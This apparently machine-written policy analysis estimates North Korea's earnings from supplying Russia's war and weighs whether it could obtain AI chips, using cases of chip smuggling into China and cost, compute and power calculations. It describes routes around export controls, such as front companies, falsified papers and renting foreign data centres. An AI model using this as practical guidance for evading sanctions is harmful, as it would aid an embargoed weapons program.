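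The known purchases, such as tobacco and communications devices, were common goods with many suppliers, and sellers had little reason to ask where the goods would end up. The same is true of the foreign electronics in North Korea's missiles. A supplier of something large, scarce and easy to trace is more likely to check the customer, and its government is more likely to check the export.

The public record probably misses some larger purchases. If a Chinese company spends a broker's yuan at a Chinese factory, the payment looks like domestic trade, and foreign investigators may never learn of it. Still, the attempt to buy the armored vehicle suggests that money is not always the main obstacle. North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit in the same year that its agent tried to buy the vehicle for less than $1 million, and the MSMT does not report that he got it.

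## What Russia has paid since 2023

Russia has given North Korea military equipment that North Korea apparently could not buy with stolen money. In 2025 a North Korean agent was trying to buy one armored vehicle with stablecoins. By then Russia had already delivered at least one Pantsir, a modern air defense vehicle, in return for ammunition and soldiers. The UN embargo prohibited what each country supplied, but Russia needed shells for its war in Ukraine. The Russian government was itself the seller, so nobody had to hide from it that the buyer was North Korea.

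### Shells, missiles, soldiers and workers

The fullest public account of the trade is MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025). North Korea began sending ammunition around September 2023, first by rail and later mainly on Russian cargo ships, some of which sailed for months with their tracking systems off. By the spring of 2025 it had sent more than 20,000 containers of munitions and related equipment. In 2024 it also sent at least 100 ballistic missiles and more than 200 heavy guns, rocket launchers and support vehicles. Kyiv Post's *North Korea Made Billions Arming Russia for the Ukraine War, Report Says* puts deliveries of the short-range KN-23 missile at nearly 250.

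Estimates of how many shells North Korea has sent Russia differ widely. One MSMT government estimated up to 9 million rounds in 2024 alone. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025. The government included more types of ammunition, which may explain part of the gap. Ukrainian intelligence thinks that by the end of 2025 North Korea was supplying up to half of the shells Russia needed in its two main artillery calibers, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea made $22 billion arming Russia* (2026).

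More than 11,000 North Korean soldiers arrived in Russia in late 2024 and fought in Kursk, a region that Ukrainian troops had entered that August. About 3,000 more had arrived by March 2025. *North Korea obtained up to $22 billion circumventing sanctions* gives a total of 16,000 to 22,000 soldiers.

Most of the MSMT's details come from individual governments it does not name, but other evidence confirms the main facts. Conflict Armament Research examined missile wreckage in Ukraine and identified it as North Korean. One missile had parts stamped with a number that probably stands for 2024. If so, it was fired within months of leaving the factory. In April 2025 North Korea and Russia both acknowledged the deployment of North Korean troops.

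North Korea also sends workers to Russia, which employs up to 25,000 of them, disguised as students, to build military drones, according to The Straits Times' *Russia taps North Korean workers to make drones under fake visas* (2026). The article summarizes the MSMT's third report, which estimates that North Korean workers in all countries earned the state up to $800 million in 2025. Before the Security Council ordered the workers home, US officials had estimated about $500 million a year.

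### Oil, air defense, missile data and bank accounts

The best-documented payment is oil. North Korean tankers made 43 trips to a terminal in Russia's Far East between March and October 2024 and collected more than a million barrels, according to an analysis by the Open Source Centre and the BBC cited by the MSMT. That is over twice the UN's annual cap on refined fuel, and the tankers did not need ship-to-ship transfers at sea to get it. But at $100 a barrel, a million barrels would cost only about $100 million.

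Russia also restored some of North Korea's access to banking. In November 2023 North Korea set up ruble accounts at MRB Bank in South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia that depends on Russia. Two North Korean banks under UN sanctions can make payments through these accounts, and one of them is the Foreign Trade Bank, which employed Sim Hyon Sop. The accounts are useful mainly for buying from Russia, because few sellers elsewhere want rubles. In February 2024 Russia also released some North Korean money that a Russian bank had frozen under the UN sanctions, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Небачені раніше суми*.

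The military help includes air defense, jamming equipment and training. Russia also shared data on how North Korean missiles performed in Ukraine, which North Korea used to improve their guidance. It could not have learned as much from test flights at home, where the missiles face no air defenses. Euromaidan Press reports that a naval version of the Pantsir, worth about $20 million, is now on one of North Korea's new destroyers and that the two countries have begun making attack drones together. It also mentions food but gives no quantities. The MSMT's report describes no Russian help with nuclear warheads.

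### Where the $22 billion figure comes from

Russia accounts for a little over $14 billion of North Korea's estimated foreign income from 2022 to 2025, according to *North Korea earned tens of billions of dollars from Russia's war* (Nasha Niva, 2026). Bloomberg Economics estimated on 7 August 2026 that this income totalled as much as $22 billion, according to *North Korea's sanctions-busting economy books a $22bn windfall since the Ukraine war* (Aris, 2026). The other $8 billion comes from sources such as trade with China, workers abroad and cybercrime. In November 2026 Lee mistakenly reported that North Korea had earned the whole $22 billion by supporting Russia's war.

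Even the $14 billion is mostly an estimate of what North Korea sent. Bloomberg took the value of the arms from CSIS, as Ekonomichna Pravda explains: $9.12 billion for ammunition, $2.38 billion for heavy artillery and $1.27 billion for ballistic missiles. It also counted $849 million for soldiers, for whom Russia reportedly pays about $2,000 a month each, plus extra for the dead. For 16,000 soldiers over the 15 months to the end of 2025, the monthly pay comes to

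16,000 × $2,000 × 15 = $480 million.

The rest must be compensation for deaths or pay for a larger force.

*Bloomberg*, as reported by ZN.ua, adds that the total could be too high or too low, that much of the money stays outside North Korea, and that Russia probably pays partly in goods and technology. The $8 billion from other sources looks low, because Chainalysis's counts of cryptocurrency theft for those four years add up to about $5.7 billion, which would leave little for exports and wages.

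### The South Korean estimates

The Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), which is run by South Korea's spy agency, estimated in March 2026 that North Korea had supplied Russia with military aid worth $7.67 billion to $14.4 billion between August 2023 and December 2025. The Insider's *North Korea supplied Russia with military aid worth up to $14.6 billion* reports that the range is wide because little is known about what the shipments contained. About $620 million of the value is for troops and the rest is for arms, according to *North Korea earns up to $14.4 billion from military support to Russia*.

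In October the institute's Lim Soo-ho put the value at about $11 billion for the same period (Park, 2026, *NK's economic growth is 'temporary' thanks to Russia-Ukraine war, study says*). That is the midpoint of the March range, so it is probably the same estimate. Lim projected about $16 billion by the end of 2026 if trade continued at the 2025 rate. In May the spy agency put the figure at $13 billion (The Moscow Times, 2026), but this is hardly independent of its own institute's work.

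KIDA, the South Korean defense institute that also estimated the cost of the nuclear program, put the total at about $20 billion for July 2023 to March 2025. Most of that is for artillery ammunition, according to The Kyiv Independent's *North Korea earns over $20 billion aiding Russia's war effort, report says*. KIDA's figure is nearly twice Lim's, although it covers eight fewer months.

Different assumptions about quantity and price can easily produce such large differences. Five million shells at $1,000 each are worth $5 billion, while nine million at $2,000 each are worth $18 billion. The shells have no real market price because the embargo bars every other country from buying them. An analyst can value them at what Russia would have had to pay elsewhere, but North Korea may have accepted much less, especially for old stock it could not have sold to anyone else.

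### How much North Korea actually received

The INSS also estimates that 80% to 96% of Russia's payment came as military technology and precision components, which satellites can't easily track. The remaining 4% to 20%, which includes cash, oil and food, would be worth between $0.3 billion and $2.9 billion over 29 months, based on the institute's full range for the total payment.

Olena Guseinova, a researcher at Hankuk University of Foreign Studies in Seoul, also found a large gap. In a 2025 study for Germany's Friedrich Naumann Foundation, she valued what North Korea had sent Russia at up to $9.8 billion and the Russian deliveries she could identify at no more than about $1.2 billion.

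The gap may exist because Russia handed over technology worth billions of dollars that outsiders can't see, as the INSS assumes, or because it paid much less than the shells were worth to it. The known equipment isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Russia would have to supply 500 naval Pantsirs at $20 million each to account for $10 billion, but a good submarine reactor design could be worth a great deal to North Korea and be handed over without any visible shipment.

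Other evidence suggests the cash was limited. The MSMT's figures imply that North Korea earned about $2.4 billion in foreign currency from all sources other than theft in 2024. Lim's $11 billion averages $4.6 billion a year, so at most about half could have arrived as foreign currency, and probably much less did. Lim also considers North Korea's economic growth of around 3.5% a year low for a country exporting so many arms. According to Park, the price of a dollar in North Korean won rose by 646.5% between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, and the price of rice rose by nearly as much. A large inflow of dollars into the markets would normally have supported the won, though the government may have kept the dollars and printed won to pay its bills.

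### Russia's payments compared with theft

The table compares what Russia paid North Korea with what North Korea stole in cryptocurrency from 2023 to 2025. The theft totals combine yearly counts from the MSMT and Chainalysis. The last row is based on the assumption that North Korea lost 10% to 50% of the stolen cryptocurrency's value to brokers' fees and discounts.

| 2023 to 2025 | Range |
|---|---|
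| Arms and troops sent to Russia, at assumed prices | $7.7–20 billion |
| Russian payment other than technology and components | $0.3–2.9 billion |
| Cryptocurrency stolen, at market value | $3.9–4.4 billion |
| Cryptocurrency income after fees and discounts | $1.9–3.9 billion |

If Russia paid full value, North Korea gained roughly two to five times as much from Russia's war as from hacking. But hacking probably brought in more money that North Korea could spend anywhere. The Binance theft may have widened that lead in 2026, while the arms trade with Russia reportedly slowed early in the year.

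The Russian payment, though, arrives as finished air defense systems, components and know-how, so North Korea does not have to find a broker, a front company or a willing supplier. The table does not capture this advantage for a weapons program.

In 2024, Lim estimated that North Korea had earned about $6.3 billion from all illegal sources between 2017 and 2023, including just over $500 million from arms for Russia, according to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Earns Over 8 Trillion Won Illegally Since Strengthening Sanctions*. His estimate for Russia alone is now nearly twice that $6.3 billion total.

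### The veto that ended the Panel of Experts

The UN sanctions have no expiry date, but the Panel of Experts needed a new mandate every year. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal in the Security Council, where thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. Russia's ambassador argued that the sanctions were no longer relevant, and Russia had wanted the Council to set an end date for them.

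The MSMT says Russia's real motive was to prevent scrutiny of its own arms purchases. The timing is consistent with this, because the Panel had begun investigating the shipments and discussed them in its last report. In April 2024 three of its experts went to Ukraine to examine debris from the missile that hit Kharkiv and concluded that the missile was North Korean. The Panel ceased to exist at the end of that month.

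Russia had turned against the sanctions before it needed North Korean shells. In December 2019 it joined China in proposing to lift some of the trade bans, and in May 2022 the two vetoed new sanctions after North Korea resumed testing intercontinental missiles. The arms trade gave Russia a much stronger reason to go further in opposing the sanctions.

### What the MSMT can replace

The Panel published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024. RUSI's *Russia is Now Actively Funding North Korea’s Nuclear Programme* describes hundreds of pages of evidence on sanctions violations around the world. The MSMT can replace much of this detail, and its members can contribute intelligence they might not have shared with a panel that included Russian and Chinese experts.

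It can also get some governments to act. Before publishing *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), MSMT notified 35 countries and gave them a chance to respond. Its earlier report on IT workers had led to action in Argentina, Pakistan, Vietnam and Laos, according to *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026). Argentina, for example, investigated a woman suspected of laundering the workers' earnings and froze some assets.

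The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) lacks the Panel's standing. The Panel wrote to governments on behalf of the Security Council, and its findings went to the Council as official UN documents. A government that dislikes the MSMT's findings can dismiss them as the view of the United States and ten of its allies and partners. North Korea calls the team a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). It rejected the Panel's work too, so the loss of standing probably matters more with countries that don't take sides. The MSMT has asked the Council to restore the Panel, but Russia could veto that too.

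### Why the votes of 2017 were not enough

The Security Council passed all of its 2017 sanctions on North Korea unanimously. Russia gave up little by voting for them, since it bought almost nothing from North Korea and needed North Korean workers only as cheap labor. Once it needed millions of shells, complying with the sanctions meant giving up a great deal.

Russia can break the bans without repealing them, because it can veto any attempt to punish it. The United States, Britain or France would have vetoed a repeal anyway. The bans therefore remain binding on every country, including Russia, which approved them and now openly ignores them.

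China's position matters even more in the long run. China has not been shown to supply weapons, but it abstained in the vote on the Panel and had already relaxed its enforcement of the trade bans. The Korea specialist Andrei Lankov compares the Russian money to winning the lottery and China's renewed support to a reliable pension, according to ZN.ua. Lim expects North Korea's arms factories to become useless if Russian orders stop. But Russia and North Korea seem to expect some trade to last, since they opened the first road bridge between them in September 2026, as DW reported.

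A partner like Russia can supply only what it has. Russia can pay with oil products, air defense systems and missiles even under Western sanctions because it makes them itself. It depends on foreign factories for advanced electronics, many of which it gets through middlemen, as North Korea does.

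## Getting AI chips under an embargo: evidence from North Korea and China

Since Russia has few AI chips to spare, North Korea would have to buy them elsewhere. Its hackers have stolen more than $13 billion in cryptocurrency, yet nobody has shown that it owns a large cluster of AI chips. Chinese buyers have obtained thousands of restricted chips, so an embargo can let many through, but those buyers, unlike North Korea, could pay by ordinary bank transfer.

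### North Korea's AI research

North Korean scientists have worked on AI since the 1990s, as Hyuk Kim describes in 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, published in January 2024. The government founded an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Kim Il Sung University opened a center for advanced technology a year later, and many universities have added AI programs since 2018. In 2022 two researchers described a battle simulation in which a program learned by trial and error, with rewards for winning, for landing a high share of its artillery shells on the enemy, and for surviving longer. Such small programs can run on an ordinary computer, so this research is not evidence that North Korea has advanced hardware.

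In *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (38 North, August 2024), Kim measured the country's AI research output by searching a database of academic articles for about 800 technical terms. He found 161 North Korean articles from 2017 to 2023, which ranked the country 145th out of 160, close to Togo. The count is rough because it omits North Korea's own journals and includes some papers that have little to do with AI, since some of the search terms are common in statistics.

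Chinese researchers co-authored about 70 North Korean publications, and other co-authors came from at least eleven more countries, including the United States and South Korea. The Security Council had banned scientific cooperation with North Korea in November 2016, but some joint papers may have come from projects that began before the ban, as Kim suggests for one on motors for industrial robots. The ban is also hard to enforce, because researchers can exchange ideas and program code by email at almost no cost.

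### The banned gaming card

The most specific public evidence about North Korea's AI hardware is a November 2025 report by the INSS, the research institute of South Korea's spy agency, that North Korean researchers had used a banned Nvidia graphics card in recent AI studies. Particle.news' *North Korea Using Sanctioned NVIDIA GPUs to Accelerate AI for Cyber Operations* and crypto.news' *North Korea weaponizes banned GPU to steal more crypto* both give the model as the GeForce RTX 2700.

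Nvidia has never sold a card with that name. It is probably a typo for the RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018, with two digits swapped. Particle.news also seems to have mistranslated the name of a science university, which it calls "Pyongyang Lee University".

The card is "banned" only in that US sanctions forbid selling it to North Korea. In most other countries, anyone could buy one in a shop. The table compares the card with the H100, a chip that many AI developers used for training in 2023 and 2024. Newer AI chips are several times faster than the H100.

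| | RTX 2070 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | 2018 | 2022 |
| Memory | 8 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory speed | 448 GB per second | 3,350 GB per second |
| Peak speed (16-bit operations per second) | about 3 × 10¹³ | about 10¹⁵ |
| Power | 175 watts | 700 watts |
| Approximate price when new | $500 | $30,000 |

About 33 RTX 2070 gaming cards would match the peak speed of one H100. They would cost only about $16,500 but use eight times as much electricity. Connecting them is a bigger obstacle than price. A large model doesn't fit into a card's 8 GB of memory, so it would have to be spread across many cards that exchange data constantly during training. The H100 has fast direct links for this and the RTX 2070 has none, so the gaming cards would spend much of their time waiting for data. Two thousand H100s could train a model with 70 billion parameters in three months. Gaming cards with the same total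 peak speed, about 66,000 of them, would probably take far longer.

Such a card could realistically handle the research topics the INSS found, including recognizing faces, tracking several moving objects, imitating voices and identifying accents. MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025) reports that North Korea has worked since the late 1990s on lightweight algorithms that need little power or data.

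North Korea may have better equipment than its published papers mention, especially in military laboratories. It could buy newer gaming cards almost as easily, such as the RTX 4090 from 2022, which has 24 GB of memory and about a sixth of the H100's speed. But in a July 2026 newsletter, the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, still referred to the country's "apparent lack of ability to acquire advanced AI chips" (HRF (2026)).

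### A chatbot that probably uses a foreign model

In November 2026, North Korean television showed "Fountain of Wisdom", which appears to be the country's first AI chatbot. Kim Il Sung University and a Pyongyang software company built it. It answers questions about science and technology in Korean or English, and users see an on-screen warning not to ask about politics.

North Korea showed an AI chatbot at an IT exhibition but has not disclosed what hardware it runs on. Analysts at 38 North think the chatbot's developers probably adapted an open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, according to Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026). The analysts also think the country's lack of large data centers could make it hard to deploy the most advanced models.

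In Radio Free Asia's *North Korea unveils AI chatbot, but puts ideological control before innovation* (2026), Kim Min-jung, who directs the INSS's technology center, said that training a large language model from scratch usually takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, but adapting a finished open-weight model to Korean takes only a few older ones. The finished model is a file, so North Korea can get the results of foreign computing without importing any chips.

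The models North Korea can train by itself seem to be far more modest. In June 2026 researchers at its State Academy of Sciences described a scaled-down version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. They trained it on Korean text and used it in a system that reads handwriting. Kim Min-jung notes that this doesn't prove the researchers used OpenAI's parameters, or that the chatbot is based on foreign technology.

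This route gives North Korea only the models that others choose to publish. The country would need a great deal of its own training compute to develop better ones.

### Foreign AI services

North Koreans also use models that run on other people's chips. *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains*, a February 2026 survey from 38 North, describes a North Korean IT worker who copied the live subtitles of a job interview into a language model and used its answers. About 20 other companies showed interest in hiring him for AI development that same day. Some of these workers have permission to steal their employers' technology, which North Korea can then use in its own AI projects. The survey also mentions Research Center 227, a new AI unit of the country's main intelligence agency, but gives no figures for its hardware.

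OpenAI has banned accounts from North Korea. *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use* (Jung, 2025) reports that soon afterwards, a North Korean propaganda video showed scholars learning about ChatGPT. *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say* (Korea JoongAng Daily) quotes Park Min-ju, a South Korean professor, as saying that North Korean universities use it. An AI company can easily block users who connect from Pyongyang, but would have much more trouble catching a North Korean IT worker in China who uses an American's identity.

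Hackers can avoid such bans by running a model themselves. Genians, a South Korean security company, reported in August 2026 that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky was doing so on its own servers. cyberwarrior76, in *THE OFFLINE TURN*, considers the finding credible but notes that it comes from a single company. Reddy (2026), in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*, reports that hackers have also abused AI coding assistants that their victims had installed.

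These services help North Korea earn money and write software, but they don't give it a frontier model, because the company keeps the parameters and sends subscribers only the model's answers. Someone could use a large model's answers to train a smaller one, but that training also requires chips.

### Cooperation with Russia

Russia and North Korea promised to cooperate on AI in the treaty they signed in June 2024. *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that their education ministers agreed in October 2026 to expand exchanges in AI. In an account published by the Russian state news site Vesti, the Russian ministry said the two sides shared experience with AI and discussed teaching Russian, but it did not mention hardware.

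A North Korean defector quoted in NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* said North Korea's challenges would be international exchange, internet access and high-performance hardware. Russia can help with exchange and internet access but is itself short of high-performance hardware.

### Whether North Korea could be hiding a cluster

A thousand H100s with their servers and cooling need roughly 1.5 megawatts, which a factory or military base could supply. Outsiders could easily miss a cluster of that size. A cluster of a hundred thousand would need about 150 megawatts, and its power lines and cooling equipment would be hard to hide from satellites, especially in a country short of electricity. The lack of evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that North Korea has a very large cluster, but a weak reason to doubt that it has a small one.

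Recent evidence from North Korea's weapons suggests that it has trouble getting even electronics simpler than AI chips. Sokolin (2026) reports in *North Korea turning to knock-off parts for missiles used in Ukraine* that Conflict Armament Research found many counterfeit American and European parts in North Korean missiles and drones used against Ukraine. Sanctions may be limiting the supply of originals, though the counterfeits may just be cheaper. A copy of a simple component may be good enough for a missile, but there is no known supply of working copies of the H100.

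### How many restricted chips reached China

China is a much better test of whether money can buy forbidden chips. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licenses to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The embargo was never complete. Nvidia designed weaker chips it could still legally sell there, and analysts estimate that it sold about a million of one of these, the H20, in 2024. Washington has since tightened and loosened the rules several times.

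The best-known estimate of smuggling comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington institute. They estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so they relied on evidence such as journalists' reports of individual deals, and on assumptions about how much smuggling went unreported. The range is wide partly because the estimate depends so much on those assumptions.

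The Financial Times reported a similar scale in July 2025. From contracts, company filings and interviews, it estimated that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the previous three months. Servers with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips were selling there for about $489,000, or $61,000 per chip. If all the chips had sold at that price, the total would be

$1 billion ÷ $61,000 ≈ 16,000 chips

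in three months, or about 65,000 a year. That is less than half of the 2024 median estimate but well within its range. Nvidia has said that it knows of no evidence that its AI chips were diverted, and that data centers built with smuggled chips make little sense because it won't service them.

### What smugglers charge

The $489,000 server cost about 50% more than a similar one in the United States. Two years earlier, in June 2023, Reuters found vendors in Shenzhen offering the A100, an older Nvidia chip, for about $20,000, twice the usual price. These figures cover different chips in different years, so they aren't reliable evidence that the markup fell. They suggest that the embargo raised prices by roughly 50% to 100% for buyers who could find a seller.

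A markup of that size would not stop a rich company. Finding enough chips is harder, since smugglers may not be able to deliver a hundred thousand on schedule at any price. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for his company, but the bans on advanced chips were a problem.

DeepSeek avoided part of that problem by buying legally. According to its December 2024 technical report, it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first American rules, and the United States did not restrict it until October 2023. V3, the most famous Chinese model of that period, is therefore weak evidence that smuggling works, though it shows how much a lab can do with a limited number of good chips.

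### Two American prosecutions

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling AI chips. He and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Justice Department. At around $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million for the scheme came from China by wire transfer. American authorities seized over $50 million in chips and cash from the wider network, so some of the chips never arrived.

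A second case is much larger but rests on accusations. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, and that the group set up thousands of dummy servers to deceive inspectors. They did not charge Super Micro itself.

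If a server with eight chips costs around $350,000, the $510 million would have bought nearly 12,000 chips. That would mean a single network moved more chips in a few weeks than the lowest estimate of the number smuggled in all of 2024.

In both cases the smugglers bought from the legitimate supply chain by giving false information about the customer. North Korea's front companies have done the same for decades. But the Chinese buyers could pay much more easily. The United States restricted the chips but left most Chinese companies free to use banks, so Hsu's customers could wire him $50 million. A North Korean buyer would first have to turn stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money and then hide where it came from.

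### Renting chips in another country

A company that can't import AI chips may be able to rent them in a foreign data center. It sends its data there, trains the model and takes home the parameters. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there with advanced Nvidia chips. This kind of rental could be legal because American export rules generally controlled where the chips went, not who used them.

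The United States has moved to close this gap. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule is only a few weeks old, so nobody knows how well it will work. Customers could hide behind other companies, but a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months, and the data center's operator would almost certainly notice such a customer.

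Moonshot, the Beijing lab that makes the Kimi models, expects that losing all access to rented chips would double the time between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). People close to a lab may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage. If the forecast is right, rented chips account for a large part of Moonshot's progress, but the company would still make progress more slowly without them.

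North Korea could try to rent chips too. Hyuk Kim warned in January 2024 that cloud services could undermine export controls that focus on physical goods, and he urged providers to check new customers more carefully. North Korean IT workers could open accounts using the false identities and foreign accomplices they already have. Small rentals would be hard to detect, and they may be enough for an adapted open-weight model.

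Renting a large cluster of AI chips would be riskier for North Korea than buying smuggled ones. The regime would have to pay millions of dollars a month to a company that may ask who the customer is and could end the contract in the middle of training, whereas smuggled chips would be harder to shut off. There is no published case of North Korea renting a large cluster.

### What China has that North Korea lacks

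China's lawful trade is large enough to hide many smuggled chips. It imported about $385 billion of computer chips in 2024. At $30,000 each, 140,000 smuggled AI chips would have been worth $4.2 billion, or about 1% of those imports. North Korea's recorded imports of all goods came to only $2.66 billion in 2025, and a shipment of servers addressed to North Korea would be illegal regardless of which chips were declared.

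China also has thousands of private technology companies with good reasons to buy servers. A supplier that receives an order from one of them, or from its subsidiary in Singapore, has to find out whether the customer is lying. North Korean buyers can get some of the same cover by ordering through Chinese companies, as they have done with missile parts. But they would then compete with Chinese labs for scarce chips, and would still have to get the servers across the border and keep them running without the maker's support.

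China can also get AI chips from domestic companies. Huawei designs them and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can produce them, but they lag behind Nvidia's. China's military is therefore still trying to get Nvidia chips for AI weapons, according to a US congressional commission's annual report, summarized in AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). The commission is generally hawkish on China, but the Chinese labs that rent Nvidia chips abroad also seem to think the domestic ones are worse.

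Even these domestic chips depended partly on deception abroad. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in 2025, citing government sources, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million of the main components for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, although American rules barred it from supplying Huawei. Other companies placed the orders, and one of them, the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, denied doing any business with Huawei. North Korea has no chip designer that could place such an order and no industry that could turn the components into working AI systems.

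Finally, China has far more people who can use the chips. Hyuk Kim's database lists about 860,000 AI-related articles from China, over 5,000 times as many as from North Korea. China's population is about 54 times larger, so it published roughly 100 times as many per person. The database misses North Korea's own journals, and article counts are a poor measure of skill. Some North Korean programmers are clearly very good, but a lab training a frontier model needs people who have already run thousands of chips together for months, and there is no sign that anyone in North Korea has had the chance to learn this.

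## What a budget of North Korea's size would buy in AI

If North Korea could find a seller, $3.5 billion would buy about 6,000 to 35,000 of Nvidia's B300 AI chips, depending mainly on what smugglers charge. Even 35,000 would give it less than 5% of the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, judging by Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that estimates how much hardware AI companies have and what it costs.

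The $3.5 billion is roughly what hackers took from Binance minus what companies had frozen by late November 2026. Launderers' fees would reduce it, and North Korea has other uses for the money, so a budget of $1 billion is a more cautious assumption.

### How many chips

The number of chips follows from four quantities:

chips = budget × hardware share ÷ (list price × smuggling markup)

The hardware share is the fraction of the budget spent on chips. The rest pays for other server parts, networking, buildings and power equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers puts the full cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking. The chips in a rack of 72 B300s cost about $2.5 million, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, while Tom's Hardware gives about $4 million for the whole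 rack. Multiplying the two fractions (26/38 and 2.5/4) puts chips at about 43% of the full cost. Using a hardware share of 40% leaves a little for spare parts, which matter because Nvidia would not service the machines.

The list price, which is what an ordinary customer pays, is taken here to be $40,000 per chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales suggests $38,000 to $49,000, and the rack figures imply about $35,000. Nvidia's newer Rubin chip costs about $55,000, but the B300 is the most advanced chip that Chinese resellers are known to offer.

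Without any markup, the smaller budget buys

$1 billion × 0.4 ÷ $40,000 = 10,000 chips.

That is $100,000 per working chip, including everything around it.

### The markup in late 2026

The smuggling markup, the black-market price divided by the list price, rose steeply during 2026. In April, a server with eight B300 chips cost about $550,000 in the United States and about $1 million in China, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. By 10 October the price in Shenzhen had passed 17 million yuan, or about $2.4 million, according to *倒卖B300* (2026) in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志). In late November sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price, according to Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

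Tighter enforcement probably explains most of the increase. The United States prosecuted suspected smugglers in March and restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad in November. The hourly price of renting a B300 in the United States fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November (方, 2026, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*), while rents in China rose by almost 10%.

North Korea might avoid most of the markup if one of its front companies bought servers from a legitimate dealer. The new rental rule may have created an opportunity to do this. Sellers have offered thousands of B300s meant for data centers with Chinese customers (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). But a dealer who knew the servers were for North Korea might charge even more than the Shenzhen price because of the risk. One vendor in Shenzhen says he already sells Nvidia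 chips to Russians and Iranians, so some dealers would probably take that risk for a small order.

### Training compute and power

A second formula gives the size of the model that the chips could train:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds of training

A B300's peak speed is about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second when it works with 8-bit numbers, as Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now do. Utilization is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice, since they spend much of their time waiting for data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 0.15 to 0.35 for the main training of Chinese models, and 0.25 is the middle of that range. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. For 10,000 chips, that gives

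10,000 × 4.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.25 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The third formula gives the electricity the cluster would need:

power = chips × watts per chip × overhead factor

Epoch AI uses 1,944 watts per chip for the rack version of the B300, including the chip's share of the rest of the server. Network equipment multiplies this by 1.14, and cooling and other losses multiply it by 1.4, for a combined overhead factor of about 1.6. Each chip therefore needs about 3.1 kilowatts.

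| Budget | Markup | Chips | Training compute in 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | None | 10,000 | 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 31 MW |
| $1 billion | 1.5 times | 6,700 | 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 21 MW |
| $1 billion | 2 times | 5,000 | 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 16 MW |
| $1 billion | 6 times | 1,700 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 MW |
| $3.5 billion | None | 35,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 109 MW |
| $3.5 billion | 1.5 times | 23,300 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 72 MW |
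| $3.5 billion | 2 times | 17,500 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 54 MW |
| $3.5 billion | 6 times | 5,800 | 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 18 MW |

The chip counts in the rows with a markup are slightly low, because those rows keep the hardware share at 0.4, as if buildings and power equipment became more expensive along with the chips. If smugglers charged six times the normal price for servers and North Korea built everything else at normal cost, $1 billion would buy about 2,250 chips instead of 1,700.

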